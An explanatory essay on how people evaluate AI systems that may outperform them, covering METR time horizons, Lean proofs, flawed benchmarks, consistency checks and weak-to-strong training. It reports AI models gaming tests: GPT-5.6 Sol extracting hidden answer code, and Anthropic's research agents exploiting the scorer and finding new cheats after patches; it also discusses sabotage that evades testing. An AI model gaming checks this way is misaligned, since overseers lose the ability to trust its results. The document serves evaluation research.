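METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests them on tasks instead of against opponents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, and models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

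METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and scores the runs automatically. Finally, it fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. Elo's formula is also a logistic curve, so a model facing a task at its horizon is like a player facing an opponent with the same rating.

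The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. These doublings are hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, unlike the Celsius scale, so nobody can say whether one model's improvement was bigger than another's. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may take more or less new ability than going from one week to two. Even a perfectly measured horizon would therefore show how much stronger one agent is than another only in hours of human work.

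In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the model's time horizon was "at least 16 hours", and only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were at least that long. If a model passed all five, and they were a random sample of long tasks, METR could say with 95% confidence only that it would pass more than about 55% of such tasks. A model that could do a month of work might get the same result as one that could do three days of work.

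### One model, three scores

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR handled these attempts.

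| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as failures probably underestimates the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it for something other than doing the task. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from outside the test and partly from the developer, which also had to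 approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Chess organisers face a similar problem when players secretly consult engines. The slides *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection* distinguish assessing how well people played from predicting how well they will play, and add the question of whether the performance was really their own. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for cheating. Its automatic scores therefore depend on people recognising illegitimate solutions, which will get harder if the solutions become cleverer than any the reviewers could devise.

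### Longer tasks and less certain results

In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), having extended the ladder with tasks that take people far longer. The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling every 3.6 months. If those second-hand figures are right, the 16-hour ceiling was a limit of one test suite, and METR could raise it by writing longer tasks. Each extension takes longer than the last, because timing a person on a week-long task takes a week.

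METR also added tasks that call for judgement, with different results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, METR's researchers can probably tell a poor evaluation from a good one. If a model's designs became better than theirs, they would have the same difficulty as club players grading a chess engine's moves by eye.

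Agents also succeed much less often in ordinary work than the week-long horizon suggests. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to company figures reported by the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, which could explain part of the trend.

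In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like these that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do. He's right that a one-week horizon doesn't mean a model can do a week of an employee's job. METR says much the same, explaining that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. But the chart can still be right about self-contained tasks even if it is a poor guide to other work. The disagreement is mostly about how far to extrapolate, and the OpenAI figures suggest that evaluators should extrapolate from the headline numbers much less than they might be tempted to.

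### What a record of results can't settle

Scoring outcomes is a good way to learn that a system is more capable than its evaluator at some kind of task, provided the system is trying to succeed. It can also show by how much, within the range of difficulty the test covers. But even an accurate average is surprisingly little help in judging a particular output. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who knows only that a new task would take an expert two hours should give GPT-5 roughly even odds, though on most such tasks the real chance is close to zero or one. To find out which, she has to check the answer, and outside a test there is usually no answer key, let alone one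 without errors.

A record is weaker still as evidence about what a system will do when nobody can check it. If evaluators run 300 tests for some kind of sabotage and see none, they can say with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for the 20 lost games, that the system sabotages fewer than about 1% of similar tasks. At that limit, a million uses could still include nearly 10,000 cases of sabotage. More tests would lower the limit, but only for situations that resemble the tests. A system that sabotages work only when it concludes that nobody will look at the result could pass every test.

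## Checking answers one could not have produced

An evaluator can sometimes confirm an answer she would never have found. Few people could say offhand which two numbers multiply to make 8,051, but anyone told 83 and 97 can check them on paper in under a minute. The gap between the effort of finding factors and the effort of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot, Paul Zimmermann and colleagues factored a 250-digit number, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core. A laptop can check their two factors by multiplying them in far less than a second.

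Someone who multiplies the factors returned by a factoring program learns that this particular output is correct, which she couldn't have learned from the program's track record. She doesn't need to know how the program works or how often it fails.

### Why some answers are easy to check

Computer scientists study this difference through a class of yes-or-no problems called NP. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. For the question "does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?", the certificate is 83.

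The standard example is 3-SAT, which gives a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" and asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies them all. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 possible choices. Once someone finds a choice that works, anyone else can confirm it by going down the list. Most computer scientists believe that no method can always find such a choice about as quickly as people can check it, but nobody has proved it.

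In October 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had made finding solutions somewhat easier. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, holds that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Inc. Russia reports that the model produced a faster algorithm, and that two of the hypothesis's developers, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are reviewing it with Ryan Williams of MIT. Even if they confirm the result, finding a solution would not become as easy as checking one, because a running time can grow more slowly than an exponential and still outgrow every fixed power of the number of variables.

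Many answers have no known short certificate. If a system reports that no choice of variables satisfies the list, it may have no short way to prove this. A delivery route of 480 km proves that a route under 500 km exists, but not that it is the shortest. To prove that its pawn push wins, the chess engine would need to give an answer to every reply, and to every reply to that answer, which would be far too much to read. An evaluator who can question a system back and forth can verify more than one who only reads a certificate. Computer scientists developed this idea as interactive proofs.

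### What a proof checker guarantees

A mathematical proof is also a certificate, but in its usual written form it can be very hard to check. Mathematicians leave out steps that they expect readers to fill in, and readers who can't fill them in have to take the author's word for it. A formal proof leaves out nothing. Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, works roughly like this:

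1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean.
2. A person or a model writes a proof, using any method at all.
3. Lean expands the proof into a long series of elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules.

The evaluator has to trust the kernel, but not whoever wrote the proof. Even a model that could persuade any human referee of a false theorem could not get the kernel to accept it unless it found a bug in the kernel. People can guard against bugs by running the same proof through checkers written by different programmers, and Lean's project news for 2026 lists a new public benchmark of such checkers. They should also check which axioms the proof uses, since a proof that assumes its own conclusion doesn't establish it.

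Humans still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. The correct statement is that for every number *n* there is a *p* greater than *n* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. If they forget to write "greater than *n*", a model can prove the statement with 3 and 5, and the kernel will accept the proof. Other mistakes are harder to see. For example, Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so a formula that divides by zero may mean something its author never intended. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of open problems written in Lean, are asked to flag and fix such mistakes.

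A statement is usually much easier to read than its proof. But a short statement can depend on many definitions, and only people who know the subject are likely to notice when one is slightly wrong.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the written paper and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different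 proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but Lean's kernel has not checked the written argument that mathematicians are reading to understand why.

The other result concerned Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics. OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists, which is part of another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that the official description of the problem excludes this kind of existence proof without further results about the theory. A follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the physicists who assessed the work mainly checked that the Lean code matched the claims in words. The posts call OpenAI's publicity fraudulent, which goes beyond their evidence. But if the objection is right, the proof is valid and its formal statement matches the English description,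 yet it doesn't solve the problem people wanted solved.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of the company's most expensive chatbot, and many of the proofs came with Lean versions.

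The "many" results that were formalised made up about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published in late November. If each family has one main result, about 215 main results had no Lean proof. OpenAI had warned that unformalised results might contain errors.

The first errors were found within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. The kernel would have rejected any formal proof that depended on the wrong sign. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

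Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. If outsiders found the error in a day, people can evidently still check some of this work by reading it. An internal audit would be weaker evidence of that, because OpenAI may have used its own models to do it.

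The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, because most of the others have had few careful readers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among the proofs Lean hasn't checked.

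Some manuscripts are so badly written that experts can't follow them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. The mathematician also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. From that verdict alone, we can't tell whether the older model was right or failed to understand a stronger model's work.

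The most awkward case may be a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim as saying the result had simplified his own work. He didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, and nobody had yet verified it. If the proof is wrong, any work he bases on it may be wrong too.

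OpenAI had done better in August, when it published ten results with a Lean proof for each, as *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes. Even then, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean's kernel doesn't check whether an idea is new or a theorem is interesting. But formalising everything before publication would have spared mathematicians much of the work they now face in checking whether the theorems are true.

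### When the answer key is wrong

Tests of AI models usually rely on an answer key instead of a proof. This makes scoring easy, but it assumes that the key is correct. In 2026, two of the best-known tests turned out to contain many mistakes.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, described on its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. The error rate is surprisingly high for a test written by professional mathematicians, though some of the errors may have been badly worded questions rather than wrong answers.

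SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model has to repair a fault, and the repair must pass a set of automatic tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having 93 software developers screen out unfair problems. In February 2026 the company published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A perfect programmer who couldn't guess what the faulty tests required would therefore score about 84% at most. Epoch separately rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

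OpenAI's audit also found that models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the expected repair can pass a test that a correct but different repair would fail, so a high score may be partly due to memory. Epoch AI's *announcing frontiermath erdos* (2026) describes another test, made up of 68 problems that had no known solution as of August 2026. Models can't have memorised solutions that nobody had, but Epoch can't look them up either, so someone has to verify each solution another way.

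Strong models help expose faulty answer keys, even when they aren't asked to check them. Suppose that 5 answers in a key of 100 are wrong. A weak model that solves 20% of the sound problems fails 76 of them, so the 5 faulty ones make up only about 6% of its recorded failures. A strong model that solves 95% of the sound problems fails only about 5 of them, so about half of its recorded failures are mistakes in the key, and anyone who investigates those failures will soon find one. OpenAI's audit worked in much the same way, since it concentrated on problems that models often failed. An audit of failures will still miss tests that accept wrong answers, because those answers aren't recorded as failures.

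Somebody also has to decide which is right when the model and the answer key disagree. So far human experts have usually been able to do this, because they could follow a correct solution once they saw it. If they could not follow a model's reasoning, they would know only that either the model or the key was wrong.

### Consistency checks

Checking whether a system's answers are consistent can be useful because, if they conflict, at least one must be wrong. Some participants in the trial by Bowman and colleagues did this informally by resetting the chat and asking the model the same question again.

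*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned the idea into a general method. The evaluator starts with a rule about how the true answers to related questions must themselves be related. For example, a country can't win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so its probability of surviving must be at least as high as its probability of winning. The evaluator then searches for questions on which the system's answers break the rule. She needs to understand the rule, but she doesn't need to know any of the true answers.

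"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests whether Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, scores related positions consistently. The engine scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating the board shouldn't change the score if the position has no pawns and no castling. Making a player's only legal move shouldn't change it either. Nor should playing the engine's recommended move, because the score already assumes best play. Swapping the two sides' positions should swap their scores.

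| Check | Positions | Scores more than 0.05 apart | Scores more than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, as one would expect of such a strong player, but some were extreme. In a position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Although the club player couldn't have found this blunder by studying the position, she could have found it by making the move and having the engine evaluate the new position.

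Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they used a program to breed positions that the engine scored inconsistently, instead of choosing positions at random. An evaluator who checks only ordinary cases may therefore judge a system too favourably.

The researchers also tested language models on tasks where the answers were not yet known or are disputed. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 forecast sporting records for successive years, and they sometimes predicted a worse record for a later year, although a record can only stand or improve. GPT-3.5-turbo also decided whether to grant bail, and was sometimes more likely to release a suspect after the researchers added crimes to his criminal record. Both models are old, and neither was better than people at these tasks, so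 the results are stronger evidence that the method works than that current models would fail.

A consistency check can also show the minimum size of an error, even to an evaluator who knows nothing about the subject. Suppose a system gives a 0.8 probability that a law will pass and, asked separately, a 0.5 probability that it won't. The two forecasts should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.3. If the right probability that the law passes is *p*, the first forecast is too high by 0.8 − *p* and the second by 0.5 − (1 − *p*). These errors sum to 0.3 whatever *p* is, so at least one of them must be 0.15 or more. If *p* is 0.65, each forecast is off by exactly 0.15. If the first forecast is exactly right, the second is off by 0.3.

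She learns much less when a system passes the check, because consistency checks can prove that a system is wrong but not that it is right. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything is consistent about every event and its negation, and also satisfies the World Cup rule. Evaluators can catch this forecaster by asking for each team's chance of winning the tournament, since the answers should sum to 1 and 48 answers of 0.5 sum to 24. But a forecaster who worked out every forecast from the same mistaken ranking of the teams would pass that check too, along with any other check that uses only the rules of probability.

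Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might one day help detect lies, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This is true of most human witnesses, who forget what they said earlier, but it may be much less true of a system that can work out the consequences of a false story faster than its questioner can. Developers can also train models to be consistent, and a model may learn to pass the checks without learning much about the subject.

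### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Without a reliable answer key, evaluators can still learn something from how often people agree with one another. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) use this agreement to test whether a model labels data more accurately than the average person who labelled it. Typical tasks are deciding whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Their method sets an upper limit on the people's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's, and compares the two.

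The limit on the people comes from the fact that two annotators must agree whenever both are right. If each is right 80% of the time, and one's being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, both are right at least 64% of the time. They must therefore agree at least that often. Running the argument backwards, annotators who agree with one another 64% of the time can't average more than the square root of 0.64, or 80%. In general:

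average accuracy of annotators ≤ √(average agreement between annotators)

The formula counts each annotator as agreeing with herself, which matters little when there are many annotators. Annotators may also agree because they share a mistake, which raises the limit and makes it less informative, but the limit still holds.

Xu and colleagues combine the annotators' labels, for instance by majority vote, and treat the model's rate of agreement with the result as a minimum for its accuracy. This rate overstates accuracy when the model makes the same mistake as the majority, and understates it when the model is right and the majority is wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that where the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. Under this assumption, the rate is too low overall.

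By Xu and colleagues' method, if annotators agree with one another 64% of the time and the model agrees with their majority 85% of the time, the model is at least 85% accurate and the average annotator at most 80%. With 2,000 test items, their formulas give about 95% confidence that the model is better than the average annotator. They applied the method to existing language datasets and concluded that, under their assumptions, several models had probably overtaken the average annotator.

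The result depends mainly on the assumption about the model, which is least safe for models that have learned from human labels. Suppose each annotator gets 95% of the easy questions right and 45% of the slightly misleading ones, and there are equal numbers of each. The average annotator is 70% accurate. If there are only two labels and the panel is large, the majority is right on nearly all the easy questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. A model that has learned to imitate the majority is therefore about 50% accurate.

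In this case, the method would certify the model as superhuman even though the model is 20 percentage points less accurate than the average human. The annotators agree with one another about 70% of the time, which limits their accuracy to 84%. The model always agrees with the majority, so the method puts its minimum accuracy at 100%. Checking the assumption directly would require the correct labels, at least for a sample of the questions that people get wrong.

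Even when the assumption holds, the comparison is with the average annotator, not with an expert. The result also applies to the set of labels as a whole, so it doesn't identify which of the model's disagreements with the majority are correct.

### Strategy and policy advice

Much of the work people might want from a more capable system can't be checked by a proof or an early result. Suppose a government asks for a thirty-year plan to stop depending on imported energy. Its officials can check the arithmetic, look up the sources and test whether the forecasts are consistent. These checks would eliminate some bad plans, but several very different plans could pass all of them, and the checks wouldn't help officials choose between one based on nuclear power and one based on offshore wind.

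Waiting thirty years might not settle the matter either. The government can follow only one plan, so nobody will see how the alternatives would have turned out, and a good plan can fail because of an unforeseeable war. Fluri and colleagues mention a smaller version of this problem in the courts. If a judge jails a suspect because a system predicts that he will reoffend, nobody can find out whether he would have done so if released. People also disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Someone who cares most about cheap electricity and someone who cares most about emissions could reach opposite verdicts on the same plan.

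Officials could ask the system to include predictions for the next year or two, such as the price of gas or the cost of a particular power line, and score them as they come due. This would be worth doing, because a system that kept getting these wrong would deserve little trust on the next thirty years. But a system could be excellent at predicting next year's gas price and poor at judging how a country should invest over three decades. It could also give accurate predictions alongside a plan that served somebody else's interests.

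## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor. Suppose officials can't tell which of two energy plans is better but still state a preference. A developer could train a model on thousands of these preferences, many of them wrong. If the model learned only to reproduce them, it would judge energy plans no better than the officials do. But it might learn what the officials were trying to judge, and judge it more accurately than they can.

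If this method worked reliably, people could get good answers that they couldn't check themselves. They still wouldn't know which answers were right, and they would have to trust that the training had worked.

### The 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea on tasks with known answers by putting a small language model in the human supervisor's place. The team, at OpenAI, proceeded as follows:

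1. They trained a small model on correct labels for some task, such as saying whether a review is positive. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
3. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could do.
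5. They tested the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on examples with known answers.

They summarised the three scores in a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the supervisor's wrong labels did not lower its score.

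The design resembles sandwiching, with a small model in place of the non-expert and an answer key in place of the expert. It needs no human participants, so researchers can repeat it cheaply with any pair of models.

### Good results on language, poor ones on reward modelling

The models were from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination the team tried, but the margin varied widely.

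On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, the PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, the chess PGR fell as the student grew. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

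The last result is the most worrying, because the reward model in RLHF is trained to predict people's preferences. With a PGR of 0.1, the student in the example above would score 62% instead of the 80% it could have scored. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models without improvements.

The researchers also found ways to raise the PGR, though none worked in every setting. On the language questions, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it made small students slightly worse. In chess, the PGR rose when the supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which then trained a larger one, and so on. This method helped only a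 little on language questions and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to continue the text of the conversations without showing it which answers people had preferred, which raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

The team learned which remedy suited which task by repeatedly scoring students against correct answers, although it held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. A supervisor without correct answers would have had to guess which remedy to use, and choosing the confidence term for a small student would have been a mistake.

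### Why a student can outperform its supervisor

It's odd that this works at all, since training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. The main explanation is that the student learned most of what it needs in pretraining. A model that has read millions of reviews can distinguish praise from complaint before it sees any labels. The labels only need to show which distinction the supervisor wants, and labels that are right 60% or 70% of the time may be enough for that.

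Burns and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear classifier to the student model's internal activations, using correct labels, to measure how easily it could read off the right answer. Training on the weak supervisor's flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. A classifier fitted to the pretrained model was right 72% of the time, and one fitted after the model had trained on the weak labels was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels.

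The supervisor's mistakes must also be hard to imitate. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of reviews at random. Nothing about a review indicates whether its label is wrong, so the rule that fits the labels best is still the correct one, and a good student can get close to 100%. Now suppose the supervisor mislabels exactly the sarcastic reviews, which also make up 20%. A student can match every label by judging whether a review sounds positive. If it does this, it will be 80% accurate, the same as its supervisor, even if it is able to recognise sarcasm.

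The supervisors in the experiment were somewhere between these cases. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had trained to match the same labels and had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty reproducing the errors of smaller models.

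A student may also do better if training stops early. With unlimited labels, it would learn to match its supervisor perfectly, and the PGR would be zero. When the gap between the models was wide, students' accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and 0.15 on the language questions. But the researchers needed the correct answers to find that moment. On the language questions, using the weak labels instead gave only about a third of the benefit.

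### When the advantage disappears

Theorists have since worked out conditions under which the student no longer outperforms its supervisor. They mostly study models far simpler than language models, so their results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

Training on too many labels can remove the student's advantage over its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a supervisor that fits a linear model to noisy data and a student that fits the same kind of model to the supervisor's predictions. The student can be more accurate than the supervisor even though it has no extra capacity and doesn't stop training early. With too few labels it learns little, and with too many it can reconstruct the supervisor's whole model, including the noise, so it does better with a number in between. The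 paper cites a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that adding labels eventually removed the advantage in language models too, even when the student was much more capable. But in the paper's second model, where the student has more features than the supervisor, the number of features sometimes limits how much of the supervisor's error reaches the student, and more labels then help.

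A strong student also doesn't make up for a very poor supervisor. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study small neural networks in which pretraining has narrowed down where the relevant feature lies without identifying it. They prove that weak labels are enough to identify it, but their bound on the student's error can't fall below a level that depends partly on the supervisor's error. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from general bounds. The supervisor must do well on new examples and be well calibrated (right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, for example), and the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

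The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one either. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a linear student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 6 when it can represent their largest error and 3 when it can't. A supervisor with large errors that the student can't represent may therefore be a better teacher than one with small errors that it can represent.

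More importantly for oversight, Li and Cai also construct two situations in which the supervisors give identical labels and the students make identical predictions, but the correct answers differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the mean squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 in one situation and raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 in the other. They prove that nobody can tell the two situations apart without some correct labels, however many unlabelled examples they have. The proof is about linear students, but the same labels and predictions can fit different correct answers for any student.

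### Borrowing correct labels from elsewhere

If a few correct labels are necessary, they might come from a related task. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used multiple-choice exam questions with known answers to train a small network to predict, from a weak model's internal activations, whether the model's answer was right. They then had the weak model answer other sets of questions, kept only the answers the network rated most trustworthy, and trained stronger models on those.

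The weak model was right 52.6% of the time, and the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Training of the student | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0.78 |
| Unfiltered weak labels | 86.0% | 0.97 |
| Filtered weak labels | 87.1% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels | 87.0% | 1 (by definition) |

The filtered labels were as good as correct ones in this case. The PGR column, worked out here from the reported accuracies, shows a weakness of the measure. Even the untrained student gets 0.78, simply because it was already much better than its supervisor. A high PGR can therefore mean that weak supervision drew out abilities that were hard to reach, or that the abilities were easy to reach and the supervision added little. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score, which gives 0.87 for unfiltered labels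 and 1.01 for filtered ones.

The filter also became less reliable when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It can use the weak model's reliability on one set of exam questions to predict how reliable that model will be on another. It would be much less useful for thirty-year energy plans, because nobody has thousands of correct answers for any similar task.

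### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic had AI agents look for better training methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced the result, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion; both were open models. The student had to learn which of two chat responses was better, a task similar to the one on which OpenAI's students had done worst.

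Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, for a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, and they shared their findings on a forum. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. The comparison with humans is uneven, because the humans tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and worked far more hours, but the difference in results is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

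People can still understand the methods. One that reached 0.93 gave more weight to labels that matched a pattern it found in the student's activations. It then trained the student to choose confidently and to make the same choice whichever response came first. This last step uses a consistency check as a training objective, and the researchers needed the correct answers to know that the student had also become more accurate.

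The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the answers without the supervisor, and some used the scoring system to discover the answers. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found other ways to cheat. Limiting how often agents could have their work scored made a difference only when the limit was drastic, such as ten times in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

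Even without cheating, the agents could score their methods on the same test as often as they liked and keep whichever did best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were therefore using the test to develop their methods, so 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method works in general. When they tried the best method on new tasks, it reached 0.94 at judging solutions to maths problems and 0.47 at judging code. The second-best method reached 0.75 in maths and made the student worse at code.

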